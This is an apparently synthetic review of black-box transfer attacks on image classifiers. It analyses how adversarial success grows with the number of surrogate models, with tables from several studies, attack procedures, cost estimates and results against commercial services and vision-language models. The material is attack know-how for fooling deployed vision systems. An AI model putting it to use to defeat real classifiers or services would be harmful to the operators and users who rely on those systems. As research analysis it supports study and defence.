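# How the success of black-box transfer attacks grows with the number of surrogate models

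## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and how success is counted

A transfer attack is a way to make an image classifier err without any access to that classifier, which is called the target model. The attacker downloads other models, called surrogate models, works out a small change to a picture that makes them mislabel it, and then submits the altered picture to the target.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced transfer attacks that use several surrogate models at once. They worked with five public networks and fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. Most later work used fewer than five surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 public models and reported that success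 keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of their number. How success grows from five surrogates to 64 affects how exposed a closed system is, because anyone can download the surrogates.

### Adversarial examples and degrees of access

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a label, usually with a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person notices nothing wrong, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. At ε = 8/255, each pixel may change by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

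An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. An attacker with black-box access has none of this. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides black-box attacks into query attacks and transfer attacks. Query attacks send the target a series of trial images and adjust each one according to the reply, which may be a full set of confidence scores or only the final label. Transfer attacks create the adversarial example offline. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly requires that the attacker have full access to one or more surrogates and send the target no queries while making the adversarial example. This matters to the operator of a closed model because a long run of near-identical queries could show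 up in its logs, while a single finished image probably would not.

Some attacks combine surrogates with queries to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes one that uses 20 surrogates and reaches its chosen wrong label after about three queries on average. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) reports fooling another network in 99.9% of cases with a single surrogate and a median of six queries. Even a few replies give the attacker information about the target that no surrogate could, so these results are weak evidence of how well pure transfer works and don't belong on the same curve as pure transfer results.

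### Why an image made on one model fools another

Lord and colleagues assumed that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so an image that fools one should come close to fooling another. Some geometric evidence supports this. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label, separated by decision boundaries. In 2016 Liu and colleagues found that these boundaries align well across different models trained on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train most public classifiers. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary therefore has a fair chance of moving it across another's.

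The alignment is far from complete. The same study found that the gradients of different models are close to orthogonal, which means the steepest direction towards an error in one model is almost unrelated to the steepest direction in another. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured an average similarity of about 0.006 between the gradients of different surrogates, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

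An attack that follows one model's gradient mostly exploits that model's peculiarities. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) on 36.5%, and ViT (a transformer with a quite different design) on 7.5%. This is overfitting in the ordinary machine-learning sense. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues extend this analogy. The surrogates correspond to training data and the target to an unseen test case, so adding surrogates should help the attack transfer.

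### The ensemble objective and one step of the attack

What the attacker would like is a picture that fools every classifier there is. Nobody can compute that, so the attacker settles for the average over the T surrogates at hand:

$$\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here x_nat is the natural picture, x the altered one, f_i the i-th surrogate and y the wrong label that the attacker wants. The loss 𝓛 is small when a surrogate gives y a high probability. The condition on the right is the budget, which allows no pixel to differ from the original by more than ε. An attacker who will accept any wrong label replaces y with the true label and maximises the average loss instead of minimising it.

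The standard way to solve this is a loop of small steps:

1. Feed the current picture to the surrogates and compute each one's gradient.
2. Average the gradients. Most attacks also mix in the averages from earlier steps, which keeps the direction steady.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the average.
4. Clip: pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

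Suppose brightening a certain pixel would change three surrogates' losses on the true label by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1 per unit. The average is +0.2, so an attacker who wants any error brightens the pixel, even though this lowers the third model's loss. Averaging keeps the effects that the surrogates share and partly cancels the rest. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a pixel can change by at most 16/255 and each step moves it by 1.6/255, so ten steps in the same direction reach that limit.

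Ensemble attacks differ in what they average across the surrogate models. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) lists losses, predicted probabilities and logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities) among the common choices. Yang and colleagues average logits.

### What counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns the label the attacker picked beforehand. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of adversarial examples tried that succeed.

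The gap between the two goals can be enormous. Wang and colleagues ran several attacks both ways, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and ε = 16/255 throughout. Three of them, known by the abbreviations OPS, DeCoWA and L2T, all transform the picture in various ways before taking gradients:

| Attack | Target model | Untargeted ASR | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | VGG-16 | 98.8% | 19.7% |
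| DeCoWA | Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 15.3% |
| L2T | Visformer | 88.0% | 93.6% |

VGG-16 looks almost defenceless against OPS when judged by the untargeted column alone, but fairly safe when judged by the targeted column alone.

In the last row, the targeted success rate is higher than the untargeted one, even though any targeted success would also count as an untargeted success. The difference must come from the number of steps, which was 10 in the untargeted runs and 300 in the targeted runs. Comparing two success rates therefore requires holding the step count fixed, as well as the goal and budget.

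Success also depends on the target model. OPS's untargeted success rate drops from 98.8% on VGG-16 to 60.9% on a model trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The perturbation budget ε matters too. In their 2024 study, Liu and colleagues used 8/255 for the targeted tests but had to cut it to 2/255 for the untargeted one, because otherwise success soon reached 100% and left no growth to measure. Two growth curves are comparable only if all of these conditions match.

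Three smaller matters of bookkeeping can also move a headline figure a good deal.

The first is the choice of images. In 2016 Liu and colleagues used only images that all five of their models labelled correctly, because fooling a model that was already wrong proves nothing, and Yang and colleagues apply the same filter. Without this filter, images that the target already mislabels count as successes in the untargeted rate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the basic attack that fooled ViT on 7.5% of images scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained target. Most of the stronger attacks added no more than about ten points, though OPS reached 60.9% and DRA 70.8%. I think this defended model mislabels well over a third of the images without any attack, and that the basic attack accounts for very little of the 39.7%.

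Average success rates can be similarly misleading when they include the surrogates. Wang and colleagues report 66.8% for a plain ensemble of four networks, averaged over thirteen models. Four of the thirteen are the surrogates, which the attack fools almost every time. The average over the other nine is 52.2%.

The studies also differ in sample size. The 2016 and 2024 studies each used 100 pictures, so any single success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The other two studies used 1,000 pictures, which reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points. With only 100 pictures, a gain of two or three points from one added surrogate can't be distinguished from sampling noise unless the experimenters average over many targets.

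### Pool, ensemble size and models per step

An attack described as using 20 models may have 20 in its pool, in its ensemble or in each step. The pool is every surrogate available to the attacker. The ensemble size T is the number of distinct surrogates used to make one adversarial example. The number of models per step, m, is how many of those surrogates supply a gradient in one iteration, and it largely determines the computing time and memory.

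In the classical attack T and m are equal, because the same models serve at every step. Yang and colleagues separate them by drawing a fresh random set of m models each time. (Their notation differs: they write n for the ensemble size and use T for the number of steps.) With a pool of s models and k steps, a given model misses any one draw with probability (s − m)/s, so the expected number of distinct models over the whole attack is

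$$s\left(1-\left(\frac{s-m}{s}\right)^{k}\right)$$

For s = 20, m = 4 and k = 10, this gives about 17.9, so an attack that never uses more than four models at once still draws on nearly the whole pool. The sampling method also matters. With two models per step, independent draws reach about 13 of the 20 models over ten steps, while setting aside models already used reaches all 20.

| Set-up | Pool | Ensemble size T | Models per step m |
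|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, same four throughout | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, new four at each step | 20 | about 17.9 | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, all at every step | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 classifier tests | 64 | 1 to 64 | equal to T |

A small experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that adding a surrogate helps almost entirely by raising the total number of models, T, rather than the number used at each step. Against four defended targets, using three models at every step gave an average untargeted success rate of 30.8%. Adding a fourth model to the rotation, while still using three per step, raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step gave 35.2%. The experiment only compared three models with four, so it doesn't show whether the same holds at 30 or 60.

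In the 2024 tests, Liu and colleagues pick the T models at random from the pool and note that results for small T vary widely depending on which models are picked. At T = 64 the only possible ensemble is the entire pool, so the last point on the curve doesn't show how another 64 models would have done.

### Are ten checkpoints ten surrogates?

All three counts depend on what we treat as one surrogate. Suppose an attacker uses ten checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at ten moments of a single training run. Each is a separate file with its own gradients and takes as much compute to run as any other model of its size, so counting files gives T = 10. But the ten share an architecture, a training set and most of a training history, and an adversarial image optimized against one will very likely fool the other nine. Together they might provide little more evidence about an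 unseen target than one model would.

Some published attacks build a surrogate ensemble from a single network. *LGV* (2022) describes an attack that samples weights during one stretch of training and uses the samples as surrogates. It keeps the learning rate high, which makes the samples less accurate as classifiers but the attack more transferable. Wang and colleagues classify LGV as an ensemble attack, along with Ghost Networks, which creates variants of one network by randomly disabling parts of it.

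The review's measurements suggest that the right count is somewhere in between. Averaged over the four transformers in the benchmark, an untargeted attack reaches 22.8% with ResNet-50 alone, 44.6% with LGV, and 54.4% with a plain ensemble of four different architectures. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because the review lists the same four source networks for every ensemble method, so it is unclear how many of them LGV started from.

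*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) offers a cleaner comparison, though its surrogates guide a query attack. All five are ResNet-18 models. Going from one surrogate to five cut the median size of the change needed for a targeted success from 20.46 to 8.39 after 10,000 queries, so adding surrogates can evidently help even when they share an architecture.

Studies usually count each model file as one surrogate, even when the models are closely related. The 64 classifiers of the 2024 study include seven VGG networks, eight RegNets, and two versions of one transformer design trained on different data. Experiments are needed to measure how much such redundancy flattens the growth curve. Redundancy is also a problem for theory. Liu and colleagues prove that the attack's loss approaches the lowest possible value as surrogates are added, but their proof treats the surrogates as independent draws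 from the population of all classifiers. They concede that public ImageNet models do not strictly satisfy this assumption, and ten checkpoints from one training run would violate it far more badly.

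## What each added model gains in small ensembles

Researchers can report the gain from adding surrogates either per model or per doubling of the ensemble. The same growth curve looks very different depending on which measure they use.

### Marginal gain and gain per doubling

Let S(T) be the attack success rate with T surrogates, in per cent. The marginal gain is the rise from adding one more model, and the gain per doubling is the rise from going from T models to 2T:

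$$\Delta(T)=S(T+1)-S(T),\qquad D(T)=S(2T)-S(T)$$

Both are in percentage points. Returns diminish when each marginal gain is smaller than the one before it, so that Δ(T+1) < Δ(T). Success still rises, but more slowly. Saturation is a stronger condition, in which the marginal gains have shrunk to almost nothing.

The log-linear law states that S(T) = α log T + C. Because log 1 = 0, C is the success rate with a single surrogate, and α sets how fast success grows from there. Putting the law into the two definitions, with natural logarithms, gives

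$$\Delta(T)=\alpha\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\approx\frac{\alpha}{T},\qquad D(T)=\alpha\log 2$$

The gain from each added model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogate models. The gain per doubling doesn't depend on T, so going from 32 models to 64 raises the success rate by as many points as going from one to two.

Suppose that an attack using one surrogate succeeds on 20% of images and that each doubling of the number of surrogates, T, adds 10 percentage points. The table compares this curve with a second hypothetical one, S(T) = 40 − 20/T, which levels off at 40%.

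| Surrogates | Log-linear curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 60% | 38.8% |
| 64 | 80% | 39.7% |

On the log-linear curve, the second model adds 10 points, the fifth adds 3.2 and the 64th adds 0.2. Returns diminish on both curves, so they have to be distinguished by the gain per doubling, which stays at 10 points on the log-linear curve and halves each time on the other. But at four surrogates the curves are only five points apart, about one standard error in a test on 100 pictures. A study that stops at four or five models is therefore unlikely to distinguish steady logarithmic growth from growth that is about to level off.

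### One to five surrogates guiding a query attack

*Diversity can be Transferred* reports results for every ensemble size from one to five surrogates. The surrogates guide a query attack, which starts from an image that the target model already classifies under the chosen wrong label. The attack moves this image step by step towards the original, querying the target each time to check whether the label still holds. At each step, it picks one surrogate at random and uses its gradient to propose a direction. The score is the straight-line distance left between the altered image and the original, so lower is better.

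The test was hard for the surrogates because the researchers trained them on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the classes under attack. The target was a ResNet-50. The table gives the median distance over 300 images for targeted attacks after 10,000 queries. The row for zero surrogates shows the same attack with random directions.

| Surrogates | Median perturbation | Reduction from the last model added | Reduction as a share |
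|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.05 | | |
| 1 | 20.46 | 6.59 | 24% |
| 2 | 13.78 | 6.68 | 33% |
| 3 | 11.14 | 2.64 | 19% |
| 4 | 9.64 | 1.50 | 13% |
| 5 | 8.39 | 1.25 | 13% |

The second surrogate helped as much as the first, and gains shrank quickly after that. The absolute gain per doubling fell from 6.68 (one model to two) to 4.14 (two to four), but as a share of the remaining distance it fell only slightly, from 33% to 30%.

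These figures measure the size of a perturbation, so converting them into success rates requires a cut-off. If an attack counted as successful whenever the distance was below 10, at most half the pictures would succeed with three surrogates and at least half with four. We can't calculate the size of that increase from the medians, because it depends on how many pictures have distances just above or below 10. The table is therefore good evidence that extra models help less and less, but it doesn't show how much each one raises the success rate.

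The same experiment has five other columns, for untargeted attacks and smaller query counts, and in three of the six the median does not improve with every added surrogate. For untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries, the medians with one to five surrogates were 1.66, 1.35, 1.14, 1.21 and 0.98, so the fourth made the result slightly worse. The same happened after 1,000 queries, where the median rose from 13.75 to 14.23. For targeted attacks after 1,000 queries, the median stayed at about 41.6 with three, four and five surrogates. The paper calls the improvement consistent, which is fair for five models compared with one but not for every step between. All five models share one architecture and the differences are small, so sampling noise could explain the reversals.

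A reversal in another test is harder to attribute to noise alone. The researchers also ran a different query attack, which uses the target's scores, with surrogates of different architectures. Targeted attacks needed an average of 3,381 queries with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and 3,502 when VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 were added. The added models were the weakest of the four when used alone (VGG-19 needed 9,769 queries), and the researchers suggest that mixing surrogates of very unequal quality can do harm. Yet in the attack that uses only the target's labels, adding the same two models cut the median perturbation after 10,000 queries from 6.22 to 3.76. The gain from adding a model therefore depends on the model, the existing ensemble and the attack. A single figure for "the gain from the third surrogate" only makes sense as an average over many choices of model.

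### From one model to four: the 2016 experiment

The first large gain from an ensemble came in targeted transfer. In 2016, Liu and colleagues used five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They held out each network in turn as the target and used the other four as surrogates. For each of 100 pictures, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one.

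With a single surrogate, targeted attacks almost never transferred. The ensemble attacks changed the images more than the first single-model attacks did, so the researchers repeated the single-model attacks with changes of about the same size, which made no real difference. The table uses these repeated runs.

| Target model | Best single surrogate | Average single surrogate | All four others together |
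|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 2.8% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 1.3% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 1.8% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 0.5% | 11% |

Averaged over the five targets, success rose from 1.5% to 32.4% as the ensemble grew from one model to four. That is about 31 points for three added models, or about 15 points per doubling if the two doublings contributed equally. The experiment included no ensembles of two or three models, so it is unknown whether they did.

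Against ResNet-152, the ensemble attack succeeded on 38% of pictures, while the four single-model attacks succeeded on 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%. An attacker who tried all four separately would have succeeded on at most 11%, even if no picture appeared twice among those successes. For GoogLeNet, the four separate attacks would have reached at most 2%, compared with 11% for the ensemble. Optimising one picture against four models at once evidently finds changes that none of the four would have led to alone.

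The optimisation method also mattered. The successful attack ran for 100 steps, but when Liu and colleagues used single-step methods, which compute the gradient only once, four surrogates gave no better targeted transfer than one. They point out that a single gradient direction passes through very few labels. In the two-dimensional slices of image space that they mapped for one picture, no model returned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so the target label was usually absent.

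Two features of the design limit how far the 32.4% carries over. First, the images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square of about 31 brightness steps out of 255, nearly twice the maximum possible under a budget of 16/255. Second, the mix of models was uneven. Each ResNet target had two other ResNets among its surrogates, and attacks on these targets succeeded 42% of the time on average. The average was 17.5% for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no closely related surrogates. Architectural similarity is the obvious explanation, but the single-model untargeted tests don't support it well, because images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images made on the other two ResNets.

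Untargeted attacks had much less room to improve. Attacks using a single surrogate fooled the target on about 80% of images on average, and using four surrogates raised this to 97% while changing the images less. A fifth model could have added at most three points, so targeted attacks are better for studying growth.

Liu and colleagues then submitted targeted pictures to the commercial service Clarifai.com, comparing 100 made on VGG-16 alone with 100 made on the four networks other than ResNet-152. Clarifai had its own set of labels, so they judged by eye whether its answers matched. It returned labels irrelevant to the true content for 57% of the single-model pictures and 76% of the ensemble pictures. It returned labels close to the target label for 2% and 18%, respectively. The changes to the ensemble pictures were about 30% larger, which could account for part of the rise from 57% to 76%.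 This is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because larger changes had not helped single-model attacks reach their target label in the offline tests.

### Why most later studies stopped at four

The four-model ensemble became a convention. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) uses Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152, and averages their logits, which it calls common practice. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) uses the same models, except with ResNet-101 in place of ResNet-152. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports that earlier evaluations usually used at most three models.

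*Adversarial Example Soups* notes that ensembles transfer better than single models but take more time and computation. Yang and colleagues compared three surrogates with four on eight targets, some defended and some undefended. Using four at every step instead of three raised average untargeted success by 4.6 percentage points, from 40.6% to 45.2%. Time rose from 4.5 to 5.4 minutes, and memory rose 38%, from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. If success grew logarithmically with the number of surrogates, this gain would correspond to about 11 points per doubling, and a fifth model would add only 3.6 points.

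Most of the papers propose a better attack algorithm and keep the surrogates the same to compare it fairly with earlier ones. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for instance, reuses a setting from an earlier study, with ensembles of four VGGs or four DenseNets. With the same four VGG surrogates, the older method fooled ResNet-152 on 50.8% of images and the new one on 81.5%. Changing the algorithm thus added over 30 percentage points, several times the gain that Yang and colleagues saw from a fourth model, so nobody can build a growth curve by combining a three-model result from one paper with a five-model result from another.

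Some studies also had little room for improvement. The neighbourhood-gradient paper reports average success rates between 92.8% and 94.4% with its four surrogates. Few studies tested larger ensembles, and the gains could be small. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, adding randomly chosen models one at a time against a small transformer brought negligible improvement beyond five.

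*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) varied the number of surrogates within the usual range. Four surrogates raised average success by around 20% over two, on both convolutional networks and transformers. The types of surrogate also mattered. Ensembles of only convolutional networks transferred well to other convolutional networks but poorly to transformers, whereas ensembles made up mostly of transformers still transferred well to convolutional networks. An attacker with four convolutional surrogates might therefore gain far more from adding a transformer than from adding a fifth convolutional network.

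### Four, 10 and 20 surrogates, with queries mixed in

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* used well over four surrogates. Its attack, BASES, averages the surrogates' losses using a weight for each, and the weights start out equal. It makes an image with these weights and submits it to the target. If that image fails, BASES tries a higher and a lower weight for one surrogate, submits an image made with each, and keeps the weight that brought the target closer to the chosen label. It then does the same for the next surrogate, using up to 50 queries in total.

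The attacker makes the first image without any feedback from the target, so its success rate measures transfer alone. Later images also use the target's replies. With 20 surrogates and a budget of 16/255, targeted attacks on VGG-19 succeeded 54% of the time at the first query and 96% within 50 queries. The paper calls this a 78% improvement, which is relative to the first-query rate; the gain is 42 percentage points. The ensemble had 20 models throughout, so the whole gain came from queries. On DenseNet-121, images made with equal weights on the surrogates succeeded 75.5% of the time, and the full attack succeeded 99.4% of the time.

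A further test on DenseNet-121 shows what the surrogates contribute to the query stage. The researchers ran Square Attack, a query method that uses no surrogates, on the same equal-weight images that had failed. With up to 500 queries per image, it succeeded on about a third of them, raising the total success rate to 83.8%. Adjusting the weights of 20 surrogates did much better with a limit of 50 queries.

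The paper compares ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates in the same way, on 100 images. Success rose with ensemble size. Against DenseNet-121, 10 surrogates reached 98% within 50 queries and 20 reached 100%. This two-point gain from doubling the ensemble is nearly meaningless as a measure of transfer, because the queries had already brought both success rates close to the maximum and the difference is only two images.

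Even the first-query rates would not isolate the effect of the number of models, because the step from four models to 10 also brought in stronger and more modern ones. The researchers built the larger ensembles by extending a fixed list. The first four models were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, all fairly old or small, and the next six included DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-101 and ConvNeXt-Small. On the unaltered test pictures, SqueezeNet was the least accurate model in the study, at 68.8%, and ConvNeXt-Small was the most accurate, at 96.8%. The list also contained close relatives of the targets, including two VGGs when the target was VGG-19 and two DenseNets when it was DenseNet-121.

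A large vision transformer, ViT-L-16, was a much harder target. In this test the attack had access only to final labels, which are too coarse to guide the weights. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights against VGG-19 instead and saved the picture from each round. They then submitted the saved pictures in order to six other models until one worked. The attack succeeded almost every time against five of the six. Against ViT-L-16, its success rate was 18% with the first picture and only 63% by the end of the sequence. One of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer and the rest were convolutional networks, so for this target the ensemble was much less varied than its size suggests. The 63% counts a success if any picture in the sequence worked, so 18% is the figure to compare with other transfer results.

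BASES also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. With 20 surrogates and a budget of 12/255, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries per picture. The attack was untargeted, used feedback from the target and was tested at only one ensemble size, so the result doesn't show how success grows with the number of surrogates. The count of 91 may also be too high. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu et al., 2022) points out that commercial services return several labels at once and that the expected one need not come first. Amazon's service, for example, labelled a baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in that order. An attack that only swapped the first and third labels would change the top label without causing a mistake.

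The paper adds surrogates one at a time only in its supplementary tests on object detectors. The goal was to make a detector miss a stop sign, again with up to 50 queries. The table gives the success rate on 100 pictures, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% (8.5) | 86% (8.0) | 74% (8.5) |
| 3 | 100% (3.9) | 99% (2.8) | 95% (5.4) |
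| 4 | 100% (2.2) | 98% (2.2) | 97% (2.1) |
| 5 | 100% (2.0) | 99% (2.1) | 99% (2.1) |

The third surrogate added between 13 and 21 points to the success rate, and the fourth and fifth added two at most. Here too, the success rate is an incomplete measure of what each model adds, because it has a ceiling and includes successes that needed queries. With two surrogates, RetinaNet missed the sign on only 27% of pictures at the first attempt, and queries raised that to 81%. The number of queries kept falling after success had levelled off, from 3.9 to 2.2 on RetinaNet when the fourth model was added, so a fourth surrogate was still useful even where the success rate had no room to rise. It also made each picture slower to compute. On the classification task, the time per query rose from 2.4 seconds with four surrogates to 18 seconds with 20.

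### Eighteen small models without queries

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* reports a test of attacks that each used up to 18 surrogates and no feedback from the target. The surrogates were small networks trained from scratch on one of three datasets with ten labels each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some were multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, with one to three hidden layers. The others were convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. The target was a ResNet-18, a much deeper network than any surrogate, trained on the same dataset.

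Untargeted success rose as the ensemble grew on all three datasets. This fits the paper's theoretical error bound, which tightens as models are added. The researchers also tracked the loss that the altered pictures cause and the spread of the surrogates' predictions, both of which their theory links to transfer. Both increased with the number of models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the spread sometimes fell, but it was about 100 times smaller than the loss and had little effect on success.

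The result extends the upward trend to 18 models in a pure transfer setting. It is weak evidence about the rate of growth, because the researchers added the perceptrons first and the convolutional networks afterwards. The target, ResNet-18, is also convolutional, so the later surrogates resembled it more closely than the earlier ones did. That order would tend to raise the success rate of the largest ensembles, where diminishing returns ought to appear. Averaging the results over many random orders would separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of their type.

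## What an added model costs, and selecting models instead of adding them

An attacker can use many surrogates without running all of them at every step, and one well-chosen surrogate can improve transfer as much as several chosen at random.

### The cost of one surrogate

An iterative attack spends most of its time computing gradients. To get one gradient, the attacker runs the picture forward through a surrogate and then works back through its layers to find how each pixel affects the loss. Some attacks do this for several altered copies of the picture at each step. With m models and c copies per step, an attack of k steps needs m × k × c gradient computations per picture. Without altered copies (c = 1), an attack that uses 64 models for 40 steps needs 64 × 40 = 2,560 gradient computations, while the usual four models and ten steps need 40.

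The running times that Yang and colleagues report follow this count closely. The momentum attack, which mixes in gradients from earlier steps, uses a single copy of the picture. With four models and ten steps, it took 5.4 minutes for 1,000 pictures. SI, which uses five rescaled copies, took 27.3 minutes, and SSA, which uses 20 copies with altered frequencies, took 113 minutes. At these rates, SSA with four surrogates takes longer than the momentum attack would with 64.

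*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* gives timings for larger ensembles on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. A ten-step attack on one image took about 2.4 seconds with 4 models, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20, or 0.60, 0.96 and 0.90 seconds per model. The first figure is probably lower because the first four models were mostly small. At 0.9 seconds per model, 64 models would take about 58 seconds per image for ten steps and just under four minutes for 40.

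Yang and colleagues' timings imply a much faster attack. Their runs with four models drawn from a pool of 20 took about 9 milliseconds per gradient, so 2,560 gradients would take about 23 seconds. Newer hardware and processing many pictures at once probably explain most of the difference.

Either way, using 64 surrogates is practical for an attacker who needs one picture. Researchers who test 1,000 pictures with many attacks need much more computing time. PGN, the slowest attack that Yang and colleagues ran, took 194 minutes with four models and would take about 16 hours with 20. Yang and colleagues point out that computing time matters even more to defenders who generate transferable examples to train a model against them.

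The memory an attack needs depends on how it combines its models. If it averages their losses, it can process the models one at a time and add up their gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. It then needs to store only one model's intermediate results at a time. Averaging logits, as Yang and colleagues do, joins the models in a single loss, so the software normally keeps the intermediate results of all m models until it has computed the gradient. Their momentum attack used 18.4 GB with four models per step and 11.2 GB with two.

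The weights take up little space. Those of four models occupied 0.96 GB, so the weights of 64 similar models would need about 15 GB and fit on a 24 GB card. Loading a model took 3.7 seconds on average, so loading 64 would take about four minutes. The attacker has to load them only once, regardless of the number of pictures.

### Four models at a time from a pool of 20

Yang and colleagues call their random rotation of surrogates the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA). Drawing a new set of four surrogates from 20 at each step takes no more gradient computations than using the same four throughout.

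All 20 surrogates were convolutional networks, including four ResNets, four VGGs and four DenseNets. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Yang and colleagues combined SEA with eight attack techniques, three of which appear in the table. TI smooths the gradient so the attack depends less on exactly where objects are in the image. The last column gives the gain per doubling from four fixed models to all 20, an increase of about 2.32 doublings.

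| Technique | Same four throughout | New four at each step | All 20 at every step | Gain per doubling, 4 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 8.9 points |
| TI | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 6.7 points |
| SSA | 92.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 2.2 points |
| Mean of all eight | 82.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 5.5 points |

With the momentum attack, drawing new models at each step gave about three quarters of the benefit of using all 20. Yang and colleagues say that using all 20 takes five times as much computation as using four. They apparently based this on the number of models, since they report no running time for all 20.

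The gain per doubling was four times as large for momentum as for SSA, mainly because SSA started close to 100%. The attacks differed less in the proportion of failures that the extra surrogates removed. The share of pictures on which the attack failed fell by roughly three quarters with momentum, from 27.4% to 6.8%, and by roughly two thirds with SSA, from 7.4% to 2.3%. The gain was also smaller on targets where the success rate started higher. On Swin, a transformer, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 52.0% with four fixed models to 87.4% with all 20, or 15 points per doubling. On Inception-v4, it started at 89.7% and rose by only 4 points per doubling.

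Adding models would also take less time than switching to a stronger technique. The momentum attack with all 20 models slightly outperformed SSA with four fixed ones, 93.2% to 92.6%, and would take about 27 minutes if the fivefold estimate is right, compared with 113 for SSA. More elaborate ways of combining four fixed models did worse than either. SMER, the best of the four such methods that Yang and colleagues tested, reached 80.4% in 93 minutes, while SEA reached 88.4% in six.

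SEA also succeeded more often than four fixed models against two commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers asked each model for a one-word label and counted any change from its answer on the original picture as a success. SEA's success rate was 52% against Qwen and 50% against ChatGLM, compared with 40% and 39% for the four fixed models. Each test used 100 pictures, and a harmless change of wording could count as a success, so these results are much less precise than those for the eight classifiers.

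In a separate targeted test, rotating through four surrogates, with three used at each step, raised average success on four defended models to 33.1%, from 22.1% with three fixed surrogates. The running time was practically the same. Yang and colleagues define success as the share of pictures that the target misclassifies and give no separate definition for this test, so it is unclear whether these figures include all errors or only pictures classified as the chosen label.

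### Distinct models or models per step

In the small test by Yang and colleagues with three and four surrogates, rotating a fourth model in helped the momentum attack as much as running all four at every step. With other techniques, rotation alone provided only part of the fourth model's benefit, about 70% with DI (which randomly resizes the picture), just over 60% with SSA, and half with Ghost Networks.

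The results with 20 surrogates allow a better comparison. The table lists average success with the momentum attack. In the third row, the attack never reuses a model.

| Distinct models T | Models per step m | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 72.6% |
| about 13 | 2 | 83.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 85.5% |
| about 18 | 4 | 88.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 93.2% |

With four models per step, raising T from 4 to about 18 added 15.8 points, or 7.3 per doubling of T. With all 20 models in use, raising m from 2 to 20 added 7.7 points, or 2.3 per doubling of m. Doubling the number of distinct models therefore added about three times as much as doubling the number used per step. Adding distinct models also requires no extra gradient computations if m stays fixed, whereas raising m from 2 to 20 multiplies them by ten.

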